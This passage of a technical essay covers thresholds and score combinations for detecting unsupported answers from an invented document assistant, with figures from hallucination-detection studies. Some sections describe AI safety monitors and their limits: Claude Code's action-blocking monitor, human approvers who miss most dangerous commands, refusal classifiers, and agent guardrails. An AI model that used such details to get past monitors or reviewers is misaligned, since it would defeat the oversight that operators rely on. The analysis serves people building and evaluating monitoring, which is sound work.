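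These calculations assume that the reviewer spots every unsupported answer. If reviewers catch only a share r of those they see, a review saves 40pr on average, and the threshold rises from 5% to 5%/r, or 10% for reviewers who catch half. Real reviewers may catch far fewer. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and had to approve the agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

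Anthropic was arguing for its automatic monitor, and the testers were approving commands during other work, so full-time reviewers would probably do better. The decline over the session is still a warning to anyone who plans to send staff thousands of mostly false alarms. At the invented costs, reviewing low-grounding answers is not worthwhile if reviewers catch fewer than 17% of the unsupported ones.

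### What counts as one alarm

A false alarm rate also depends on the alarm unit, the thing that one alarm counts against. A monitor may check every sentence of an answer, every answer in a conversation or every action in a task, while the staff or the user bears the cost once per answer, conversation or task. If each check has a false alarm rate of p and a good task includes n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

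1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a task gets n independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1% for p = 5% and n = 10, as Gao calculates, and 64.2% for 20 checks. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, since one badly scanned document can set off an alarm every time the assistant uses it. Without any assumption about dependence, the rate for the task lies between p and the smaller of 1 and np. For ten checks at 5%, that is between 5% and 50%. The rate is lowest when the false alarms all happen on the same tasks, and highest when no task has more than one.

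The operator works backwards from the acceptable false alarm rate per task to a limit for each check. If a task has ten independent checks, keeping its rate to 5% requires a false alarm rate of at most 0.51% on each. Dividing 5% by ten gives a limit of 0.5%, which works whether or not the checks are independent. The two limits are so close that there is little reason to rely on independence here.

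If an employee asks the invented assistant five questions in a row and gets five supported answers, the low-grounding alarm has a 34% chance of going off at least once, assuming false alarms on different answers are independent. If a reviewer then reads the whole conversation, three alarms in it take no more time to review than one. But if the alarm ends the conversation, false alarms cut off about a third of these employees.

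In Claude Code, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would give a session with 100 independently checked actions a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic therefore chose not to stop the session at each alarm. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent is notified and looks for a safer way to proceed. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, counting both justified blocks and false alarms.

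### Asking people how much risk they accept

Costs such as 2 and 40 are hard to determine in practice. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, propose starting with the people responsible for the application. The operator lists what could go wrong, including legal, financial and reputational harm, and asks these people how much of it they would tolerate. The operator translates their answers into acceptable error rates and looks for a threshold that meets them on labelled data. This order prevents the team from picking a convenient threshold and justifying it afterwards.

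Stakeholders' preferences are difficult to translate into numbers. Sarmah and colleagues suggest presenting stakeholders with hypothetical trade-offs and fitting a mathematical function to their choices, or giving them a questionnaire, though they acknowledge that the questionnaire has limitations. They leave the choice of method outside the paper's scope and assume that the stakeholders have supplied the numbers.

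Even a numerical target can be ambiguous. In one of their examples, stakeholders accept "only 5% hallucination" from an application. If this means that up to 5% of delivered answers may be unsupported, the invented assistant meets the standard without an alarm, because only 4% of its answers are unsupported. If it means that up to 5% of unsupported answers may go undetected, the alarm must catch at least 95% of them, and the low-grounding alarm fails.

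Stakeholders may find it easier to say how many wasted reviews they would accept to catch one unsupported answer. If they say 19, that gives the 5% threshold. Their past decisions are also evidence of the trade-offs they accept. When Anthropic added the slower check to Claude Code's monitor, it avoided about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions but missed about another 10% of the dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, which is only a guess, Anthropic would have avoided roughly 800 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it missed.

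### Budgets that companies have accepted

AI companies have published some figures on how often their safety classifiers interfere with users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that this refusal rate and the computing cost had limited the system's practical use.

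The replacement from Cunningham and colleagues has separate budgets for its two steps. A probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which uses more compute, and the two together flag 0.05% for refusal. The team measured these rates on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had set the thresholds of their earlier versions to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, those versions refused between 0.036% and 0.073%.

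A company can tolerate more alarms if each one does less damage. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, so a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this rerouting happens in under 5% of sessions.

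| System | What an alarm does | Rate | Measured on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, first classifiers | Refuses | 0.38 points added | Conversations | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, later classifiers | Refuses | 0.05% | All requests | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocks one action | 0.4% | Harmless actions | Anthropic |
| Gemini cyberattack probe, in tests | Starts a countermeasure | 0.7% | Short, ordinary prompts | Kramár and colleagues |
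| Same probe | Starts a countermeasure | 6.7% | Short, harmless security questions | Kramár and colleagues |
| Fable 5 | Switches to a weaker model | Under 5% | Sessions | Forrester |

The rates are not directly comparable. Those for Claude Code and Gemini count only false alarms, but those for Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 also include justified alarms. A rate per session will also be higher than a rate per request for the same classifier. The Gemini figures come from a test of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. Kramár and colleagues say only that their findings informed the probes Google deployed.

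None of these budgets can simply be copied to a document assistant. If the invented operator allowed alarms on only 0.05% of answers, it would get 50 alarms a day, which would catch only about 1% of the 4,000 unsupported answers even if every alarm were correct. Such a tight budget works for Anthropic because very few people ask for help with weapons, and because a refusal is a serious problem for someone with an innocent question. Checking an answer in the background barely affects the reader, if at all, so the invented operator's limit is the 3,000 reviews a day that its staff can manage.

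## Choosing scores that fail in different ways

The scores have to concentrate the unsupported answers among the 3,000 that the hypothetical operator's staff can review each day. A second score helps only if it catches unsupported answers that the first one misses, or clears supported answers that the first one flags. Two scores that look different can still fail on the same answers, and an operator can often predict this from how the scores work, before anyone labels any cases.

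### Confidence scores

The cheapest confidence scores reuse the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens as it wrote them. If an answer has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the mean token log-probability is

(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

and the minimum is the log of the smallest pᵢ. Raising e to either figure gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that 19 tokens of a 20-token answer have a probability of 0.99, and the remaining one, which gives the length of the warranty, has a probability of 0.1. The mean then converts to 0.88, which looks safe, while the minimum converts to 0.1. The minimum is better at exposing one shaky detail, but it also drops when the model merely had several good words to choose from. A compromise is to average the lowest tenth of the token scores, as Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues do in *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025), a study of sign language translation.

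Scores based on token probabilities take almost no extra computation if the provider returns those probabilities, but how well they detect wrong answers depends on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch had a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters give each answer twice, first briefly and then in detail. The mean over the brief answer detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the mean over everything the model wrote, including the formatting.

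Agreement over resamples is the share of k further answers that match the one the user received. Semantic entropy sorts the k answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

−Σ q log q,

where q is the share of answers in each group. If eight answers all give three years in eight different wordings, the entropy of the wordings is log 8, or 2.08, but the semantic entropy is zero. If five give three years and three give five years, it is 0.66. Both scores are expensive. Eight resamples per answer would mean another 800,000 answers a day for the invented assistant, and Alves and Vermeersch left such scores out of their comparison because of the cost.

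An operator can also ask the model about its own answer. One way is to show it the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the score, which takes one short extra call. Stated confidence takes even less compute, because the model only adds a number to its answer. When Alves and Vermeersch had the Gemma model grade its answers in a separate call, with the source passage in view, the grades had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for the confidence it stated along with its answers.

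When a model confidently misreads a document, these uncertainty scores all tend to miss the error, so adding a second one usually helps little. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested three uncertainty scores on answers that Qwen3-4B wrote to questions about short passages. The best single score detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.674, and a combination of the best scores reached 0.690. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, trained to check answers against the passage, reached 0.870.

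### Scores with few distinct values

A score with only a few distinct values allows only a few thresholds. Suppose the invented assistant states a confidence below 90 for 1,500 answers a day and exactly 90 for another 40,000. An alarm on low stated confidence can flag 1,500 answers a day or 41,500, but not 3,000, which is the number the staff can review.

Real models also produce scores with few distinct values. Across 10,705 answers, the Gemma model's stated confidence took only 8 distinct values, and its grades took 13. For each score, Alves and Vermeersch calculated how many answers could be released without review while keeping those answers at a target accuracy. Without filtering, 81% of the answers were correct.

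| Score | Distinct values | AUROC | Released at 90% accuracy | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | Many | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Mean token log-probability | Many | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate decision model | Many | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Model's grade of its own answer | 13 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

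Laya and the model's own grades have nearly the same AUROC, but at the 90% target Laya could release more than half the answers, while the grades could release almost none. Too many answers shared the same few grades, so lowering the threshold to the next grade let in a large block of answers at once. Having many distinct values was not enough for Laya at the 95% target, where it could release almost nothing because too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong.

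Calibration figures can hide this problem. The stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by only 7 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for the probe, because the stated numbers clustered near the overall accuracy. Rescaling corrected most of the probe's error, but it can't help the stated confidence much because answers with equal scores stay tied. Agreement over eight resamples also produces ties, since it has only nine possible values. An operator can get a finer score by using the probability the model assigns to its verdict instead of a number it writes out, or by breaking ties with another score.

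### Grounding scores from outside the model

An external grounding score needs only the documents and the answer, so it works with any model. The simplest kind uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, computes

1 − max cos(answer, passage),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists and the maximum is over the retrieved passages. A high value means that no passage resembles the answer.

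An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Sinha takes the best passage for each sentence of the answer, and then the worst sentence:

1 − min over sentences (max over passages P(passage entails sentence)).

This score compares a sentence with one passage at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when the sentence correctly combines two passages. Sinha's third score is the share of an answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents. A blend averages the three scores.

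Sinha then set a threshold for each of four benchmarks, aiming to catch 95% of the hallucinations.

| Benchmark | Source of the hallucinations | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries by several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | Plausible errors by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

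The blended score caused no false alarms on correct answers when the errors were made artificially by swapping in answers to other questions. Swapped answers have little in common with the document, and they averaged 0.49 on the blended score, compared with 0.11 for correct answers. On HaluEval, hallucinations averaged 0.33 and correct answers 0.30. Catching 95% of the hallucinations required a threshold so low that every correct answer also set off the alarm, which is more false alarms than flagging 95% of the answers at random would have caused.

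Averaging three scores did not help on HaluEval, where each score alone had a false alarm rate of 98% to 100%. All three scores improve when an answer resembles the documents, and a plausible error resembles them almost as much as the truth does. For example, "The warranty lasts five years" has the same subject and nearly the same wording as "The warranty lasts three years". A test on artificial errors would not have revealed this weakness.

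A language model judge did much better. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini the document and the response and asked for a one-word verdict. On HaluEval it wrongly flagged 7% of the good answers, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha had not calibrated it to the 95% target, so its false alarm rate is not directly comparable to the similarity scores' 100%. For a fairer comparison, Sinha estimates that at a detection rate of 67% the similarity scores would still have a false alarm rate of about 78%, compared with the judge's 7%.

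However, this doesn't show how the judge would perform at a 95% detection rate, because its one-word verdict leaves no threshold to adjust. To reach that rate, an operator would have to flag a random 85% or so of the answers the judge had passed, which would raise the false alarm rate to 86%. A judge that returned a probability might do far better, but Sinha didn't test one. The judge's result also comes from only 200 examples on one benchmark.

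Some entailment models are stronger than the one in the blend. Sinha also tried two entailment models together, which had a false alarm rate of 57% at a detection rate of 93%. Parchiev and colleagues trained an entailment model on RAGTruth's labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on answers to questions. It reached only 0.63 on summaries and did no better than guessing on texts written from structured data.

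### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checking splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the documents. The usual grounding score is

number of supported claims / number of claims.

The share of supported claims hides isolated errors in long answers, since an answer with 19 supported claims and one invented claim scores 0.95. An alarm meant to catch any unsupported claim should therefore use the score of the least supported claim instead. Checking each claim separately takes one model call to extract the claims and up to one more for each claim. It can miss errors in how the claims fit together, such as a condition that the extraction step drops.

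How a score treats claims that the documents neither support nor contradict is especially important. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two common tools, RefChecker and RAGAS, on answers to financial questions, using GPT-4.1 as the checker in both. They set up RefChecker to count an answer as hallucinated only if a claim contradicted the source, so claims the source didn't mention could pass. RefChecker caught 12% of the hallucinations in GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and RAGAS caught 77%. The rule about unmentioned claims probably explains part of the difference. That rule is wrong for the invented assistant, because its alarm should catch those claims.

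### Decision models as judges

A judge that reads the whole answer at once needs only one call, but using a strong language model as the judge for every answer is expensive. Several companies now sell decision models, which return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts instead of writing text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model. Their most relevant test used 2,675 RAGTruth responses that people had checked against source documents. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's figures, and the precision assumes the invented base rate of 4%.

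| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Cost per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 68.5% | 3.2% | 47% | $3 |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 19% | $8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 70% | 6% | $16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 12% | $410 |

Perplexity's model, Jev and GPT-6 Sol all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of good answers that pass. At a low base rate, however, their alarms would differ greatly in quality. Part of the difference comes from the default threshold of 0.5, which an operator can change.

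Changing the threshold sensibly requires probabilities that match how often the models are right. Across all five kinds of error in the study, four decision models had an average confidence 4 to 12 percentage points above their accuracy. The gap was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna, the fifth decision model, and 16 for GPT-6 Sol. Confidence separated the decision models' right verdicts from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73, so it is somewhat useful for deciding when to get a second opinion.

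The models made some of their errors with high confidence. Four of the decision models made 10% to 30% of their errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, while Luna made 47% of its errors at that level and Sol made 69%. On the RAGTruth responses, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. Sol's figures are not fully comparable because it had to state its probabilities as text. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. Operators therefore can't rely on a published calibration figure and have to calibrate the judge on answers from their own systems.

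A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the response. Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy of 85% on responses by Llama 2 models but only 54%, close to guessing, on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and 80%, respectively. Perplexity's model also caught only 57% of the hallucinated responses with a single marked error, compared with 96% of those with three or more. An assistant built on a strong model will probably make isolated, subtle errors, so Perplexity's model, the cheapest judge in the table, may do much worse on its responses than the overall figures suggest.

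### Grounding scores from inside the model

Internal grounding scores are meant to measure whether the model used the documents while it wrote. They require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with most commercial models unless a smaller open model processes the same text as a stand-in.

The most direct signal is attention, the set of weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, average these weights over all parts of the model. For each generated token t they compute

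c(t) = max over source sentences (total attention from t to the sentence),

and they usually average c(t) over a generated sentence to get its grounding score. A low score means that the model spread its attention thinly. The score is almost free, because the model computes attention anyway.

Its quality varied a lot between models. On summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports, it detected poorly supported sentences with an AUROC of 0.77 for a model with medical training, but only 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues reached even 0.59 only by using the highest c(t) in a sentence instead of the average, a choice they made on the same data. Embedding similarity reached 0.76 and 0.70, so it works better than Sinha's results suggest when errors stray further from the source. Attention also shows only which text the model attended to. A model can attend to the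 right two figures in a company filing and still subtract them wrongly, as in many of the confident errors that Wang studied.

Another approach compares what the model writes with what it would have written without the documents. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, run the model a second time with random documents in place of the retrieved ones and measure how much its prediction for each token changes. With their default settings, the measure simplifies to

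E = ½ ‖m(retrieved) − m(random)‖²,

where m is the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities and with each embedding scaled to length 1. If E is near zero, the documents made no difference to that token.

Yeh and colleagues also estimate how much the model relied on stored knowledge. They calculate what it would predict if it stopped after each layer l, and then compute

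I = Σ l (1 − min(p_l / p, 1)) / Σ (l / H_l).

Here p is the final probability of the model's top choice, p_l is that token's probability after layer l, and H_l is the entropy of the prediction at that layer. I is high when the top choice emerges only in the late layers, which Yeh and colleagues interpret as the model adding information from memory. The hallucination score is the average of ½I − ½E over all tokens.

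LUMINA had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth, depending on the model, and beat the best confidence score for three of the four models. On HalluRAG, a smaller benchmark, it reached 0.92 to 0.99. It assumes that the retrieved documents are relevant, correct and sufficient. It can also score a supported answer as if the model had ignored the document. For example, if the model would say that the warranty lasts three years even without the document, swapping the document changes little, although the document fully supports the answer. An answer that relies heavily on a document but misstates it may also get a good score.

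*InterpDetect* uses the same contrast with a trained classifier. An attention head is a component that computes one set of attention weights. For each head, Tan and colleagues find the passage it attended to most and measure the cosine similarity between that passage and the generated sentence. For each layer, they measure how much the feed-forward part, where models are thought to store much of their knowledge, changes the prediction. This gives 476 numbers per sentence from Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, and the classifier uses 341 of them.

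Because the small model can process text from any other model, Tan and colleagues also tested the classifier on GPT-4.1 mini's answers. The classifier caught 94% of the hallucinations with 63% precision, while GPT-5 as a judge caught 66% with 92% precision. The labels came from another detector and two language models, so some of these apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. Computing the scores took 42 seconds per answer. At that speed, the invented assistant would need 49 GPUs running continuously.

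A probe is much faster. It computes

σ(w · z + b),

where z is a list of the model's activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled cases, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. What a probe measures depends on its labels. With right and wrong answers as labels, it is a confidence score, and with supported and unsupported answers, it is a grounding score. Parchiev and colleagues trained probes and a Qwen3-4B judge on RAGTruth's support labels and compared them with GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special training for the task.

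| AUROC on RAGTruth | Questions | Summaries | Texts from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B judge | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The probes nearly matched a commercial judge, although they read the activations of a stand-in model that hadn't written the text. Their main weakness is unfamiliar material. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained had an AUROC of 0.88 on questions like those in its training data and averaged 0.82 on six other question sets. The share of answers it could release at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%, even with a new threshold chosen on the new questions. The model also answered fewer of those questions correctly, which explains part of the drop.

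### Testing whether two scores complement each other

An operator with labelled answers can test whether two scores fail on different answers by measuring their correlation separately among the bad answers and among the good ones. The correlation over all answers is misleading because any two useful scores tend to look worse on bad answers, so they will correlate even if they are unrelated within each group. In the invented example, low confidence and low grounding are unrelated within each group, but they would have a correlation of 0.16 in a test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers.

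Suppose that the operator adds another grounding score, which also misses 20% of the unsupported answers. If two scores miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

With ρ = 0, both scores miss the same 4% of the unsupported answers, or 160 a day. With ρ = 0.5 they both miss 480, and with ρ = 1 they both miss the 800 that the original score missed. The formula also works for false alarms. If each score wrongly flags 8% of the supported answers, both flag the same 614 a day with ρ = 0, 4,147 with ρ = 0.5 and all 7,680 with ρ = 1.

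A low count of shared errors can wrongly suggest that two judges fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of responses that both judges got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. On the RAGTruth responses, the overlap between Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol was only 0.13. But Perplexity's model mostly misses hallucinations and Sol mostly raises false alarms, and these two errors can't occur on the same response, so the overlap could hardly have been larger.

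Perplexity's model missed about 297 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 55 good responses, while Sol missed 56 and wrongly flagged 499. They could share at most 111 errors (56 misses and 55 false alarms), and an overlap of 0.13 means that they shared about 104. If their errors had been independent among hallucinations and among good responses, they would have shared about 34. Perplexity's model missed nearly every hallucination that Sol missed, so their verdicts are much like those of a single judge with a lenient and a strict threshold. Using both would gain little unless their probabilities contain information that the verdicts don't.

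The correlations show whether a gain is possible, but the operator still has to measure it. To do so, they should fit the combination on some of the labelled cases, then compare it on the rest with the better of the two scores, at the same false alarm rate. Almost any combination would look good against the weaker score. The operator should repeat the comparison on the confident answers alone, since a confidence alarm lets these through.

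Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a cascade in which Perplexity's model passed its least certain verdicts, about a fifth of the total, to Jev. Balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth responses rose by 1.9 points when they chose the share of verdicts to pass on using the same data, and by 1.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.8) when they chose it using other data. They had picked the models using all the data, so even the smaller figure may be slightly too high. A majority vote of three decision models did worse than Perplexity's model alone. For responses that contradict themselves, no cascade beat the best single model.

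Combining confidence scores with a grounding score can bring a larger gain. Hamidullah and colleagues measured grounding by checking how a sign language translation model's output changed when they hid the video or replaced it with the wrong one. They compared this score with three confidence scores and with a combination of all four, using two models on two datasets. Only one of the models had been trained on written labels for individual signs.

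| AUROC for detecting hallucinations | Best confidence score | Grounding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with sign labels | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| German, with sign labels | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Chinese, without sign labels | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| German, without sign labels | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Combining the scores beat the better single score by 0.06 to 0.07 for the translator with sign labels, but by at most about 0.01 for the other translator, where each score already worked well alone. The size of the gain may not carry over to company documents, because the test used video and its labels came from an automatic comparison of words.

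At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the combination also made more mistakes than grounding alone. For the Chinese translator with sign labels, accuracy fell from 96% to 75% even though the AUROC rose. The combined score ranked the translations better, but 0.5 was no longer a good threshold.

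## Joining the scores into one rule

An operator can join a confidence score and a grounding score in several ways. An AND rule raises an alarm only when both scores meet their conditions, and an OR rule raises one when either does. A fused score combines the two into one number, such as a weighted sum, and needs a single threshold. A cascade uses a score that takes little compute to select which answers go on to a check that takes more.

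### The assistant's four groups

A threshold on each of the two scores divides the invented assistant's 100,000 daily answers into four groups. The counts follow from the invented rates if the scores are assumed to be independent among unsupported answers and among supported ones. For example, 60% of the 4,000 unsupported answers are confident and 80% of those have low grounding, so 1,920 unsupported answers are confident with low grounding.

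| Group (invented assistant) | Unsupported | Supported | Share unsupported | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, low grounding | 1,280 | 1,536 | 45.5% | 20 |
| Confident, low grounding | 1,920 | 6,144 | 23.8% | 7.5 |
| Unsure, good grounding | 320 | 17,664 | 1.8% | 0.43 |
| Confident, good grounding | 480 | 70,656 | 0.7% | 0.16 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of all unsupported answers that fall into a group, divided by the share of all supported answers that do. For unsure answers with low grounding, it is 32% divided by 1.6%, or 20.

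An AND or OR rule flags some of these groups and passes the rest. The daily costs below use the earlier invented figures of 2 per review and 40 per unsupported answer that reaches the reader.

| Rule (invented assistant) | Alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low grounding | 10,880 | 80% | 8% | 29.4% | 53,760 |
| High confidence AND low grounding | 8,064 | 48% | 6.4% | 23.8% | 99,328 |
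| Low confidence AND low grounding | 2,816 | 32% | 1.6% | 45.5% | 114,432 |
| Low confidence OR low grounding | 28,864 | 88% | 26.4% | 12.2% | 76,928 |

The rule that uses low grounding alone costs the least. At these costs, a review is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%, and only the two low-grounding groups are above that level. The confidence score therefore affects only which of their answers staff should review first when they can't review them all.

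### Why "confident and poorly grounded" is less precise

The rule "high confidence and low grounding", meant to catch confident but unsupported answers, has lower precision than low grounding alone (23.8% compared with 29.4%), even though it adds a condition.

The reason is that confidence is still mild evidence of support. In the invented example, 60% of unsupported answers are confident, compared with 80% of supported ones. High confidence therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is unsupported by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, while low confidence multiplies them by 0.4/0.2, or 2. Requiring high confidence removes the low-confidence answers from the low-grounding group, even though they are the most likely to be unsupported.

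Requiring high confidence would raise precision only if, among low-grounding answers, the unsupported ones had high confidence more often than the supported ones. An operator can check this by labelling a sample of low-grounding answers. The condition could hold for some scores, since Kuleshova and colleagues found that copying faithfully from a document can raise entropy, which would make some supported answers appear to have low confidence.

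The joint condition selects the errors that readers are less likely to notice. If the operator counts only confident but unsupported answers as bad, the joint condition raises precision from 17.6% to 23.8%. It is the right rule for that target, but it is worse than low grounding alone at detecting unsupported answers in general.

The difference matters most when reviewers are scarce. If the hypothetical staff spend their 3,000 daily reviews on the 2,816 unsure answers with low grounding and 184 of the confident ones, they find about 1,324 unsupported answers. If they review only confident answers with low grounding, they find about 714, fewer than the 882 they would find by picking low-grounding answers at random.

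Reviewing the confident group first makes sense only if its errors do more than about 1.9 times as much harm as those in the unsure group, because a review finds an error 45.5% of the time in the unsure group and 23.8% of the time in the confident one (45.5/23.8 ≈ 1.9). That may well be true where readers check hesitant answers and trust the others, but the operator needs some evidence for it.

### The best possible ranking

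The Neyman–Pearson lemma, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, identifies the best rule for a given set of scores. Let x be an answer's pair of scores, P₁(x) the probability of that pair among unsupported answers and P₀(x) its probability among supported ones. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x).

Among all rules with a false alarm rate of at most α, the one with the highest detection rate flags every answer with L(x) > c, passes every answer with L(x) < c, and flags a random share of those with L(x) = c. The operator chooses c and the share so that the false alarm rate is exactly α.

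The proof is short. Let r\*(x) be the chance that this rule flags an answer with scores x, and r(x) the chance that some other rule does. Since r\* is 1 wherever P₁ exceeds cP₀ and 0 wherever P₁ is smaller, the product (r\* − r)(P₁ − cP₀) is never negative. Adding it up over all possible scores gives

D\* − D ≥ c(F\* − F),

where D is a detection rate and F a false alarm rate. F\* equals α and F is at most α, so the right side can't be negative, and D\* is at least as high as D.

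In the invented example, the operator should first flag unsure answers with low grounding (a likelihood ratio of 20), then confident ones with low grounding (7.5), then unsure ones with good grounding (0.43), and finally confident ones with good grounding (0.16). This order also ranks the groups by risk, because multiplying each group's ratio by the same base-rate odds, here 1 to 24, gives the odds that an answer in that group is unsupported.

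The rule "high confidence and low grounding" does not flag the top group. It detects 48% of the unsupported answers, with a false alarm rate of 6.4%. At the same false alarm rate, the best rule would detect 68% by flagging all of the top group and a random 75% of the next one.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the lemma to guardrails that block an AI agent's actions, and concludes that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat the likelihood-ratio rule. Extra information can't worsen the best achievable trade-off, but Ray notes that it need not improve it at the operator's chosen error rate. In the invented example, adding the confidence score doesn't help at a false alarm rate of 8%, where the best rule is just to flag low grounding. At 1.6%, adding the score doubles the detection rate from 16% to 32%.

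The lemma treats all unsupported answers as equally bad, so an operator who thinks confident errors do more harm should multiply each answer's risk by its harm and rank by the product. It also assumes that the operator knows the ratios, which have to be estimated from a limited number of labelled cases. And as Ray points out, the lemma covers a single decision that doesn't affect later cases. However, an agent may try another action after a block, and an employee may rephrase a question.

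Real scores can also divide answers into groups with very different risks of error. In *DUD*, Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) computed two scores from a model's internals on reading-comprehension questions, one for its attention and one for its feed-forward parts. They set each threshold so that a quarter of the correct answers exceeded it. The model was wrong in 16.8% of cases when neither score exceeded its threshold and in 72.0% when both did.

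### When the scores depend on each other

The four groups' counts rely on the assumption of independence. Without it, the rates of the single scores only set limits on how often both conditions hold. If one condition holds for a share a of the cases and another for a share b, both hold for between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

of them. Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. At least one condition holds for between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

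Among the invented assistant's unsupported answers, 80% have low grounding and 60% are confident, so between 40% and 60% meet both conditions, or 1,600 to 2,400 answers. Among the supported answers, 8% have low grounding and 80% are confident, so between 0% and 8% meet both, or 0 to 7,680 answers. An operator who has only measured each score separately therefore knows only that the precision of the AND rule "high confidence and low grounding" is between 17% and 100%.

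The OR rule has narrower limits in this case. It flags any answer with low confidence or low grounding, which includes 80% to 100% of the unsupported answers and 20% to 28% of the supported ones, so its precision is between 11% and 17%. Ray uses the same bounds for a guardrail that blocks an action when any of several judges flags it. With two judges, both extremes are possible, and an operator can't rule them out without counting how often both judges are wrong on the same action.

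*ReAP* (2026) reports such counts for two alarms, a predictor and a detector, on robots controlled by AI models. Each model made 150 runs.

| Which alarms went off | OpenVLA, failed | OpenVLA, successful | π₀, failed | π₀, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

The predictor missed 17 of OpenVLA's 75 failed runs, and the detector missed 30. They missed 13 of the same runs, compared with about 7 expected if their misses were independent. They also shared 6 false alarms, compared with about 2 expected under independence.

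OpenVLA had equal numbers of failed and successful runs, so the likelihood ratio for each combination of alarms is the number of failed runs with that combination divided by the number of successful ones. The ratio is 6.8 when both alarms went off, 2.4 when only the predictor did, and 0.5 when only the detector did. An OR rule would add 4 detections to the predictor's 58, but also 8 more false alarms. With π₀, the detector alone caught 9 further failures and raised only one false alarm, so the OR rule was clearly worthwhile. These counts are small and come from one training run, but they show that the same two alarms can need a different rule when the monitored model changes.

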